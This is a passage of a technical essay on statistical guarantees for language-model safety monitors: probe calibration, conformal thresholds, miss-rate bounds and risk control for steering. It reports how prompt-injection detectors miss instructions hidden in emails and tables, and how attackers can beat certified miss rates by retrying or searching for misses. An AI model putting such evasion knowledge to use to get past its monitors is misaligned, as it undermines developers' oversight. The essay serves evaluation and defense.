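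In the theorem, "in probability" refers only to σ(w·h), the probe's own score. Nothing in the derivation is random, and the corrected state satisfies the constraint every time. The theorem therefore shows that the probe's estimate of toxicity is at most p, but not that at most a fraction p of the responses will be toxic.

Cheng and Amo Alonso give a sufficient condition for controlling the text itself. For every possible vector at that layer, the probe's score must equal the score an external classifier would give the model's eventual output. They acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. A probabilistic guarantee could require only that at most a share p of the steered responses are harmful, which means q ≤ p in the formula for residual harm. This would be valuable because, in the running example of 100,000 cases with a 2% base rate, lowering q from 10% to 1% would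 reduce the residual harm rate from 0.39% to 0.13%.

The safety guarantee requires the probe to be calibrated at the cut-off p, because every correction places a state exactly there. Good calibration at other probabilities doesn't help. The probes' validation accuracy, about 90% for toxicity in the middle layers, doesn't show that they are calibrated at p, because a classifier can be on the correct side of 0.5 nine times in ten and still be badly miscalibrated at 0.01.

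The probe must also be calibrated on steered states. This is the transfer premise stated numerically. LiSeCo changes a state only along w, so the text can stay toxic if later layers use other directions. In the running example, 1,900 of the 2,880 flagged cases would have been harmful without steering. If steering changed only the probe's score, those 1,900 would still be harmful, and q would be 66% however small the chosen p.

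Cheng and Amo Alonso train the probes on the last token of complete texts, but the controller applies them to each new token of an unfinished response. They also train the probes to predict the external classifier's score, so the probes inherit that classifier's errors.

### Correcting for the base rate

The toxicity probes' training data came from 30,000 online comments, selected so that the toxic and non-toxic labels were balanced. A probe calibrated on such data overstates the risk on ordinary traffic, where harm is rarer. Bayes' rule gives the correction in terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm):

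new odds = s/(1 − s) × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_train/(1 − π_train)].

With balanced training data, the last factor is 1. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so at a base rate of 1% the new odds are 0.01/0.99, a probability of 1%.

| Score after balanced training | Risk at a 1% base rate | Risk at a 90% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 99.9% |

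For ordinary users, the probe's probability overstates the risk, since a limit of p = 0.01 would correspond to a risk of about one in 10,000. If most of the traffic comes from attackers, the same limit could correspond to a risk of 8.3%. These figures apply to unsteered states and assume that the proportion of harmful cases changes but the distribution of scores within the harmful and harmless groups does not. Attackers can be expected to change both the proportion and the distributions.

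The correction doesn't change the miss rate if the developer moves the cut-off to match. A cut-off of 0.5 on the old scale becomes 0.01 on the new one, and the probe accepts exactly the same states. If the developer corrects the scores but keeps the cut-off at 0.5, the probe will accept states that used to score up to 0.99 and will miss more harm.

### LiSeCo's measured results

In their toxicity test, Cheng and Amo Alonso gave each of three models between 160 and 186 prompts, each the first ten words of a comment. Half of the prompts had led to toxic continuations without control. The same external classifier scored the training comments and judged the results, so the test favoured the method.

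Lowering the permitted score steadily reduced the share of toxic continuations, and a setting near 0.01 produced clearly fewer than no control did. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe the relationship as monotonic but not an identity, so a setting of 0.1 does not mean 10% of continuations are toxic. Even the most extreme settings did not remove all toxic or negative text. The probes were more accurate for toxicity (about 90%) than for sentiment (about 80%), but steering moved toxicity over a narrower range. Cheng and Amo Alonso take this as a sign that a property can be easy to read from the hidden states without being fully controllable through them.

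Steering from English to Spanish worked much better, and its results can be compared directly with the limit, which allowed the probes to assign English a probability of at most 0.5%. The table gives the average probability that the continuation was not in Spanish, according to an external language classifier.

| Text to be continued | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 1.3% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
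| Poems | 1.3% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1.4% | 39.3% | 1.4% |
| Computer code | 11.1% | 71.3% | 6.9% |

All twelve figures are above 0.5%. The excess for Llama and Mistral on ordinary prose may mean very little, since the values are so uniform that the classifier may never assign a probability above about 99%. Gemma's results show a real failure, because Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese and the probes had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish. A harm probe could fail in the same way if steering pushed the model from a kind of harm in the probe's training data to one that was absent from it.

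Correcting a single layer can achieve little even when the constraint is satisfied. When Cheng and Amo Alonso steered only the last layer, the average probability of Spanish was between 0.40 and 0.45 for the three models. Steering from layer 8 onwards raised it to between 0.92 and 0.99. Every corrected state met its own layer's constraint exactly in both set-ups.

### What recalibration can repair

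Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the probe. Temperature scaling divides the raw score (the number that goes into the sigmoid) by a constant T, chosen to fit held-out labelled cases. If a probe is overconfident and T is 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so temperature scaling alone cannot make the base-rate correction above, which requires adding a constant to the raw score.

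Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the share of harmful cases observed near it, but never gives a higher score a lower estimate. If equal numbers of held-out cases score about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the harmful shares of these groups are 2%, 5% and 4%, the method merges the last two groups and assigns both 4.5%.

Neither method can rank a harmful case above a harmless one that the probe scored higher. At best, the probe accepts the same cases as before with better-calibrated probabilities, so the trade-off between misses and false alarms does not improve. Both methods also require labelled cases like those the system will meet. If the cut-off is low, there must be enough of these for the accepted cases to include some harmful ones.

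Recalibration is simpler for a steered system like LiSeCo because the corrected states all have the same score, p, so there is no curve to fit. The developer can only let the model finish its responses from those states, have the judge label them, and replace p with q, the share labeled harmful.

### Confident misses under attack shift

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examines what happens to a detector's probabilities when attacks change. The attacks are prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions to a model in the material it processes. The detectors are classifiers that read text, so their error rates do not apply to activation probes, but calibration is calculated the same way for both.

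Biswas tested three published detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct attacks and ordinary requests, then kept it fixed. The hardest tests placed an instruction at the end of an email or a table. Some instructions inserted scams or misinformation, while others ("hijacks") changed the model's behaviour with harmless-looking requests, such as encoding its answer. The results table also includes results with the threshold reset to flag 1% of the harmless documents in the new test.

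| Detector and hidden instruction | AUROC | Missed, fixed threshold | Missed, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, scam or misinformation | 0.444 | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI, hijack | 0.424 | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, scam or misinformation | 0.894 | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, hijack | 0.625 | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M, hijack | 0.585 | 96.7% | 100% |

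The fixed thresholds caught more attacks because they also flagged far more than 1% of the harmless documents, up to 39.7% for ProtectAI.

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 is severely miscalibrated at the cut-off. It accepted 104 of the 150 hijacks and about 665 of the 778 harmless documents. Every accepted document had an attack score below 0.4%, but 13.5% of them were attacks. Part of the gap comes from the high share of attacks in the test, but even at a base rate of 1%, about 0.8% of accepted documents would be attacks, twice the maximum if the scores were calibrated.

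Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, can hide this. It groups cases into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its actual share of attacks, weighting each bin by its number of cases. On scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of 0.062, which Biswas says would pass a standard audit. But only 7.2% of the documents in that test contained attacks, so a detector that scored every document at zero would have had an error of 0.072.

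Biswas proves that if m attacks with scores near zero get past a detector in a test of N cases, they add at most m/N to the calibration error. In the running example, the probe's 100 misses in 100,000 cases would add at most 0.001. The overall calibration error limits how far πβ can be from the value the scores imply, but the developer must divide that error by π to bound β. At a base rate of 1%, a calibration error of 0.01 is compatible with missing every harmful case.

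Biswas instead computes the error on attacks alone, which gives 0.907 for the same detector and documents. This figure is useful, but "calibration error" is a misleading name for it, because it measures how far the scores of attacks fall below 1. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can do badly on this measure. The calibrated probe in the worked example, with scores of 0.002 and 0.9, would have an error of 0.26 on its harmful cases.

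Resetting the thresholds separates two kinds of failure. ProtectAI ranked hidden attacks slightly worse than chance, so neither a new threshold nor recalibration could fix it. Biswas also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a detector. It missed 80.5% of hijacks at its fixed threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents instead of the intended 1%. Its ranking was still good after the attacks changed, but its threshold was too strict, a fault that recalibration can address.

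The same instruction can also get a different score depending on the text around it. ProtectAI gave harmless-sounding hijack instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 when they were inside a document. With 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction, the score was 0.007. With meaningless padding of the same length, it was 0.600, so length alone does not explain the drop.

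When Biswas ran the hidden instructions against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 41% succeeded, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had missed 60% of the successful ones. The missed attacks had very low scores, averaging between about 0.001 and 0.007. Biswas concedes that this is partly because the thresholds were low, since a miss by definition scores below the threshold.

Low-scoring misses are a problem for systems that send only uncertain cases to a second check, as Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold design does. An attack that scores 0.002 doesn't look uncertain, so the system doesn't send it to the second check.

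## Statistical bounds on the miss rate

A developer who can't trust a probe's output probabilities can still count its misses on runs without steering. The count is exact for the tested cases, but a certificate must also cover untested ones. The strength of its guarantee for those cases depends mostly on how many harmful cases the test included.

### What n harmful cases can prove

Suppose the developer has already fixed the probe and its threshold and tests them on n harmful cases, drawn independently from the population of interest. If the true miss rate is β, the chance of seeing k misses or fewer is

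P(K ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) βⁱ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the β at which this chance falls to a small number δ. If the true rate were any higher, so few misses would occur less than δ of the time. With δ = 0.05, this is a 95% confidence bound, meaning that it comes out too low in at most 5% of such tests.

If the probe misses nothing, the equation reduces to (1 − β)ⁿ = δ, and the bound is

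β ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3. The table gives the number of harmful cases needed to support various bounds.

| Bound on β, at 95% confidence | Cases needed, no misses | Cases needed, one miss | Cases needed, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

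The 0.5% row matches the cap worked out earlier for a base rate of 2%. Collecting 598 harmful cases from ordinary traffic at that base rate would take about 30,000 labelled responses. If only one response in a thousand were harmful, it would take about 600,000.

In BarrierSteer's best result, on Gemma-2-9B, none of nine static attack methods produced harmful text for any of the 80 HarmBench behaviours that Tran and colleagues had held out of training. If each behaviour counts as one case, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or 3.7%. A test this small therefore can't rule out that the attacks still work on about one behaviour in 27.

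Even 3.7% is not a bound on β, because many of the 80 behaviours would have produced no harm without the safeguard. The undefended model produced harmful text for 50 of them under AutoDAN, an attack that optimises prompts automatically, and for only 4 when the request was made directly. BarrierSteer does not alter the output when it misses a case, so a miss in any of these cases would have produced harmful text. The reported attack success rate is 0% for both, which means no misses in 50 and 4 cases respectively, so β is at most 5.8% for AutoDAN and 53% for direct requests.

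### The conformal threshold and its proof

The binomial bound takes the threshold as given. Conformal prediction uses the harmful cases to choose it. Each case's score is the lowest b(h) in its response, as under the any-step rule, so the harmful cases with the highest scores are the hardest to catch. Let α now stand for the largest miss rate the developer will accept. The procedure has three steps:

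1. Score n held-out harmful cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Flag every new case that scores at or below the k-th smallest score.

With 99 harmful cases and α = 5%, k is 95. The probe flags everything up to the 95th smallest score, and four of the calibration cases lie above it.

The probability that this rule misses a new harmful case is at most α. To prove this, add the new case to the n calibration cases and rank all n + 1 by score. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The rule misses it only if its score is above the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that its rank is at least k + 1. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so the probability of a miss is

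(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The last step holds because k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1). In the example, a miss requires the new case to rank between 96th and 100th out of 100, which has a probability of exactly 5%. Tied scores can only reduce the probability of a miss, because the rule flags cases whose scores equal the threshold.

If α is below 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n and the rule has to flag everything. The smallest useful cap is therefore 1/(n + 1), so a 5% cap requires at least 19 harmful cases and a 1% cap at least 99. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the same limit, which is 3.8% for a quadcopter warning system calibrated on 25 unsafe flights.

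The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the probe, which affects only the number of false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, demonstrated this with warning systems for robots. Their method guarantees that at most a chosen share of the situations that turn out unsafe occur without an alert. One system warned drivers when a model predicted that another car would come too close. Calibrated on 50 to 70 unsafe situations, it had an average miss rate within the guarantee over 100 random splits of the data, and its false alarm rate was well below 1% on one of the two driving datasets.

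A second system predicted whether a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successes. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failures and raised false alarms on 4% of the successes. Luo and colleagues then replaced the score with random noise. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

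They also proved that if a warning rule uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most α for every possible distribution, its false-alarm rate must be at least 1 − (n + 1)α, where n is the number of unsafe cases. With nine unsafe cases and a 5% cap on the miss rate, the false-alarm rate is at least 50%, however good the score is.

### The average guarantee and the high-confidence one

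The conformal guarantee averages over the random draw of both the new case and the calibration set. A developer draws one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold for every user. In the example with 99 cases, there is a 44% chance that this threshold's true miss rate is above 5%. The guarantee still holds because lower rates from other calibration sets keep the average at or below 5%, but it does not limit the miss rate for the particular set the developer drew.

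Luo and colleagues consider the average guarantee reassuring for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, whose failures may be correlated. A model developer is in the company's position because the same threshold applies to every harmful request.

One paper argues that correlated failures are not a serious concern in practice, because the miss rate varied little between its data splits. At a target miss rate of 6% on one of the driving datasets, the variance was 0.0014. But this is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so miss rates near 10% can't have been unusual. Some of the spread probably comes from the small number of unsafe test cases.

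The high-confidence alternative requires the threshold itself to be good with probability at least 1 − δ. Tong and colleagues do this by choosing a different rank. They take the smallest k for which

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ.

Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmful cases exceed. Setting the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration score gives a miss rate above α only if that score is below q, which requires at least k of the n calibration scores to be below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, so the sum is the probability that the threshold's miss rate exceeds α. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) proves the bound in the same way.

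With 99 harmful cases, a 5% cap on the miss rate and 95% confidence, k is 98 instead of 95. Only one calibration case then lies above the threshold, and the chance that the true miss rate exceeds the cap falls from 44% to 3.9%. The stricter threshold will also cause more false alarms.

Choosing a threshold that misses at most 5% of the sample is no better than the conformal rule in this respect. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each and set a threshold for each dataset that kept the observed error at or below 5%. The true error exceeded 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better. Tong and colleagues' own rule kept the true error at or below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets.

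Both guarantees come from the same distribution. When scores are continuous, the true miss rate at the k-th smallest harmful score follows a Beta distribution with parameters n − k + 1 and k. Its mean, 1 − k/(n + 1), is the conformal guarantee, and its 95th percentile is the high-confidence bound, which is 9.0% for the conformal threshold in the example. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) contains an early version of this Beta bound, and Gao applied it to harmless cases instead of harmful ones to cap false alarms.

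The same percentile is also the Clopper–Pearson bound for n − k misses in n cases. The developer can therefore set the threshold on the same harmful cases used to certify it without loosening the bound, provided the rank k depends only on n, α and δ and not on the scores.

| Cap on the miss rate | Fewest harmful cases, average guarantee | Fewest harmful cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
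| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Confidence therefore requires about three times as many cases. Luo and colleagues make the gap look much larger because they compare the conformal rule with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is very loose for rare events. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 600 cases to certify a 5% miss rate even if the probe missed none of them, whereas the exact binomial calculation requires 59.

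Both rules cap the miss rate but don't limit the false-alarm rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls both by letting the classifier abstain. The error rates then cover only the cases it classifies, so the developer needs another way to handle the rest, such as human review.

### What counts as one case

All of these formulas assume that the n cases are independent, but a probe tends to catch or miss the states of one response together. BarrierSteer's training data for Gemma-2-9B include 668,665 unsafe hidden states. If a developer tested a probe on that many new states, found no misses and counted every state as a case, the formula would give a bound of about one miss in 220,000. But the training states came from only 320 behaviours, and 320 cases without a miss support a bound of 0.93%.

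Counting prompts instead of tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. Applying nine attack methods to each of the 80 test behaviours would make 720 prompts. If these were independent and the probe missed none, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.42%. But the nine prompts for each behaviour all ask for the same thing, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated requests, though possibly more than a single request. Without a measurement of how strongly their errors coincide, the defensible sample size is 80.

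Luo and colleagues had the same problem with traffic data, because cars in one scene influence each other. They drew one trajectory at random from each scene. A developer could likewise draw one response at random from each behaviour, or from each user if some users send many similar requests.

The conformal rule requires only that each new case, on its own, be exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the new cases may depend on one another. Gao notes, however, that exchangeability without independence is not enough for the high-confidence bound.

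### Data the probe has already used

The harmful cases used to set the threshold must not be used to train the probe. A probe with millions of parameters can learn to give very low scores to the harmful cases it was trained on, and a threshold based on those scores would be too low for new harmful cases, which score higher. Kotte (2026) proves in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that a combined score keeps its guarantee if the formula for combining the parts is fixed independently of the calibration data, for example by fitting it to separate data.

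Splitting the data this way leaves few harmful cases for each step when such cases are rare. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. Their procedure trains the classifier on half of those 60 cases and uses the other 30 to set the threshold. Thirty cases are just enough to cap the miss rate at 10% with 95% confidence, but too few to cap it at 5%. For their best classifier, they suggest that a 20% cap at 90% confidence might be reasonable if political scientists can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

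*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* uses a nearest-neighbour score, which allows the same 25 unsafe flights to be used for both classification and calibration. A conventional classifier had to set aside 10 of those flights for calibration, which raises the smallest miss rate it can enforce from 3.8% to 9.1%. BarrierSteer's neural networks also need separate calibration data.

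Using the test data to choose among several systems also weakens the bound. If a developer picked one of BarrierSteer's seven steering strengths after comparing them all on the same 80 behaviours, a simple correction would be to divide δ by seven. This would raise the bound for a setting with no failures from 3.7% to 6.0%.

Kotte avoids the correction for multiple tests by testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first one that fails. A developer who keeps adjusting the probe until the test result looks good has no fixed order and can't say how many settings to correct for.

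### Subgroups

A bound on the overall miss rate can hold even when a probe detects some kinds of harm very poorly. If a probe catches every request in 90% of the harmful population and half of those in the remaining 10%, its overall miss rate is 5%, even though half of the requests in the smaller group get through.

The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which multiplies the data needed. For the 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a 5% cap at 95% confidence requires 59 harmful cases in each, or 826 in all. For 95% confidence that all 14 caps hold at once, the developer can divide δ by 14, which raises the requirement to 110 cases per category, or 1,540 in all. Tran and colleagues' test set has 80 prompts per category, but only about 23% led to harmful text without steering, which leaves about 18 harmful cases per category on average. Even with no misses, 18 cases support a bound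 of only 15%.

This works only for groups that the developer thought of in advance and can recognise. Luo and colleagues list such guarantees as future work, giving the example of a driver warning system that is equally reliable whether or not it is raining. For a language model, the group that matters may be one that nobody has identified, such as requests worded mildly enough that both the probe and the judge miss them.

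### When future harmful cases differ

One kind of change does no damage. The threshold depends only on harmful cases, so the bound on β holds even if harmful requests become more or less common. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by deleting safe situations from their calibration data. (The contribution of misses to residual harm, πβ, still grows with the base rate.)

A change in the harmful cases themselves is more serious. Statisticians measure such a change by the total-variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any one event. A miss is one such event, so the miss rate can rise by at most d, and a cap of α becomes α + d. If 10% of future harmful cases come from a new attack that always gets past the probe, and the rest resemble the calibration cases, d is at most 0.1. A 5% cap then becomes 15%, and the true miss rate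 could be as high as 14.5%.

Realistic values of d can be large enough to make the bound useless. In the experiment described earlier, Karne's linear probe missed 6% of bluntly worded requests and 57% of indirectly worded ones at the same threshold, so the distance between the two populations is at least 0.51. A developer who calibrated on blunt requests and met indirect ones could promise only that the miss rate is below about 56%, even with a 5% cap.

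The developer also cannot know d in advance. Estimating it requires harmful cases from the new population, and a developer with enough of them can recalibrate the threshold directly.

If the change is known, weighting can correct for it. Each calibration case is weighted by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. Suppose half of the calibration cases are direct requests and half are role-play prompts, but role-play will make up 80% of future harmful cases. Direct requests then get a weight of 0.4 and role-play prompts 1.6. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, including the new case's weight in the total. This restores the guarantee if the ratios are right. It can't correct for an attack that is missing from the calibration data,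 because there is no case to weight.

Another approach is to raise or lower the threshold after each observed outcome. Kotte tested this on language models' errors in tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. When the data changed gradually, the adjustments reduced the share of violated targets from 60% to 4%. When the test data came from a different dataset, both a fixed threshold and every adjustment speed Kotte tried missed the error target in 14 of 16 transfers. The method also requires feedback on whether each accepted output was wrong, which is rarely available to a safety monitor because users seldom report its misses.

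A developer can at least look for signs that the attacks have changed. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) do this in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* using the hidden states that incoming attack prompts produce. For each known attack method, they calculate a conformal p-value, roughly the share of that method's calibration prompts that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. Their detector averages the evidence over ten prompts and raises an alarm only if no known method explains the recent prompts for three steps in a row.

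The detector recognised 45.8% of unseen attack methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the prompt history recognised 64.8%, so roughly a third to a half of new methods went unnoticed. Adding either one to an existing safeguard caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded, which makes them useful as a warning. The detector also needs a run of prompts from the same source, so it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one success. Its p-values are valid for a single prompt from a known method, but Qian and colleagues point out that this validity does not extend to a stream of prompts checked against the same calibration data.

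### Attackers and red-team samples

An attacker can exploit a small miss rate through repeated attempts, without changing the population of harmful requests. If each fresh request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the probe, an attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 tries and a 95% chance in 59. Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence also takes 59 test cases without a miss, because both calculations solve (1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05 for n, where β is the miss rate. A developer who has tested n cases without a miss can't rule out a miss rate that would give an attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success in n similar attempts.

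Attackers who search for misses can succeed far more often than the certified average miss rate suggests. Once they find a miss, they can resend it or vary it slightly. Their requests then come almost entirely from cases the probe accepts, and the miss rate on those requests can approach 100% while the certified average remains correct for the original population. Raising the confidence level or sample size does not fix this, because exchangeability fails as soon as someone uses the probe's decisions to choose new cases. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) states that its results on fixed attack templates do not guarantee robustness against adaptive adversaries.

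Harmful test cases usually come from red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system. A single miss is enough to refute a claim that the probe misses nothing. Red-teaming can also support a valid bound on the miss rate for a stated procedure, such as "requests that this attack program generates for behaviours of this kind", if the test cases are fresh, independent outputs of that procedure.

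Red-team cases can also stand in for ordinary harmful traffic if they get past the probe at least as often as future harmful cases will, at every threshold the developer might choose. A threshold that caps the miss rate on the red-team cases then also caps it on the future ones. This condition is plausible when skilled testers are compared with casual users, but much less so when they are compared with attackers who start work after the system is released and can study the chosen threshold. The condition may also fail if the testers' prompts were difficult for an earlier version of the probe but are easy for the new one.

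Red-team prompts are rarely independent. If ten testers write 600 prompts, and each tester mostly varies one or two ideas, the effective number of independent cases may be closer to 10 than to 600. If the probe misses none of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.5% for 600 independent cases but 26% for 10.

A claim about attack methods that do not exist yet requires counting each tested method as a single case. If nine methods all fail, the upper bound on the share of new methods that can defeat the safeguard is 28%, provided that new methods come from the same pool as the old ones and that the probe was not trained on any of the nine. BarrierSteer's static tests do not meet the second condition, because its training data came from the same nine methods.

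## From a bound on the probe to a bound on the text

A valid cap on the miss rate, β ≤ α, directly limits harmful text if the system blocks every response that the probe flags. Misses are then the only source of harm, so the residual harm rate is R = πβ, where π is the base rate. R is therefore at most πα. With a 5% cap and a 2% base rate, at most 0.1% of cases end in harmful text. If the developer doesn't know π, or expects attackers to change it, the only safe bound is α, because π could be as high as 1. Both bounds assume that the system withholds the whole flagged response before the user sees any of it.

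This argument fails for steering, because a flagged case can still end in harmful text and the cap on β doesn't limit how often that happens. In the running example of 100,000 cases, misses cause 100 harmful responses and steered cases another 288. A developer who measured only the miss rate couldn't rule out that all 2,880 steered cases end in harmful text. R would then be 2.98%, higher than with no safeguard.

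The developer can fill this gap by having the judge label a random sample of steered responses. If the judge finds no harmful responses in 299 independent samples, the harm rate of steered text, q, is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Since the system steers 2.88% of cases in the example, steered responses add at most 0.03% to R. Adding the 0.1% from misses gives a bound on R of about 0.13%. The joint confidence is only 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

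### Testing the whole system

A more direct approach is to treat the model, probe and controller as a single system and test the text it produces. The developer samples n prompts from the expected traffic, runs the complete system on each, and has the judge label the responses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing a setting from such data. Let λ be the setting, with larger values meaning more caution, and let R̂(λ) be the share of the n responses that are harmful at that setting. From here on, α is the highest acceptable harm rate for the text. The rule picks the least cautious λ for which

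(n/(n + 1))R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the harm rate the developer would observe if one more harmful response were added to the test. With n = 1,000 and k harmful responses, it equals (k + 1)/1,001. Nine harmful responses give 0.999% and ten give 1.099%, so a 1% target allows at most nine. With fewer than 99 prompts, no setting can meet that target, even if every response is harmless.

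Like the conformal threshold for misses, this rule guarantees only an average over possible test samples. After nine harmful responses in 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the system's true harm rate is about 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this variation between samples in a medical imaging task, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels that a model missed. They set a 10% target and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

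Testing the text need not take more labels than testing the probe. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of responses are harmful takes 2,995 prompts without a harmful response. At a base rate of 2%, a blocking system could reach the same bound by showing that the probe misses at most 5% of harmful responses, which takes 59 harmful cases with no misses. Finding those cases in ordinary traffic means labelling about 2,950 responses, so testing the probe takes far fewer labels only if harmful cases are available from another source, such as red-teaming. However, a cap on the miss rate β still holds if the base rate changes, while a bound on the harm rate of the text applies only to the mix of prompts in the test.

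The guarantee also depends on which loss the developer chooses. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) calibrates its threshold on safe prompts with safe completions, so its guarantee limits how often the system interferes with harmless responses but does not limit harm. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, controls harm by using a loss of 1 when the system executes a harmful action. With α = 0.01, *CORA* describes this as a guarantee that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but the formula divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the system blocks half of them, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

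### Why the loss must be monotone

The proof of the rule adds the new prompt to the n test prompts. Let λ′ be the least cautious setting at which at most a share α of all n + 1 responses are harmful. Under exchangeability, the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of a harmful response at λ′ is at most α. The developer can't compute λ′ without the new response, but under the rule they count that response as harmful, so the setting they choose is at least as cautious as λ′. If extra caution never turns a harmless response into a harmful one, the chance of harm at the chosen setting is also at most α.

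That last condition is monotonicity. Blocking satisfies it because a stricter threshold only removes responses, as long as the random draws stay the same. Steering may not, because a stronger correction produces different text, and a prompt that the model refuses at one strength can get a harmful answer at a higher one. The threshold τ also loses the property if the system steers what it flags, since steering can make a harmless response harmful. In Tran and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, adaptive attacks succeeded less often at strength 0.1 than at the stronger settings, although the variation between runs was large enough to explain the difference.

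Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. In a milder example, a developer tries 50 steering strengths, each with a true harm rate of 1.5%, plus a final setting that refuses everything. The target is 1%, the developer tests on 1,000 prompts, and outcomes at different strengths are independent. Each strength has about a 7% chance of passing by producing nine or fewer harmful responses, so about 97% of the time at least one of the 50 passes and the developer deploys a system that exceeds the target. The true harm rate never rises with strength in this example, so monotonicity must hold for each prompt, not just on average.

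Outcomes at real strengths would be correlated, which makes a lucky pass less likely, but a developer can't rely on that. The simplest repair is to count a prompt as harmful at a given strength if its response is harmful at that strength or any stronger one. This restores the guarantee, though it works well only if the original loss is nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, which roughly means that leaving out one test case has little effect on the result.

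Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep the original rule and bound how far it can overshoot. With m candidate settings, the expected harm exceeds α by at most

√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

With seven steering strengths and 1,000 prompts, the excess is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,700 prompts, and with fewer than that the bound is not useful to a developer with a 1% target. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive tighter bounds for losses with low variance, which should help when harm is rare.

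The most cautious setting must also meet the target. The strongest correction doesn't guarantee this, since some attacks on BarrierSteer succeeded even at its highest strength. Refusing every request does guarantee it, so the developer should add that as the final setting.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the monotonicity requirement by treating each setting as a separate hypothesis. For harmful and harmless labels, the procedure is as follows:

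1. List the candidate settings before looking at the test data.
2. For each setting, count the harmful responses k and compute the p-value P(K ≤ k), where K is the number of harmful responses in n independent cases if the true harm rate is exactly α.
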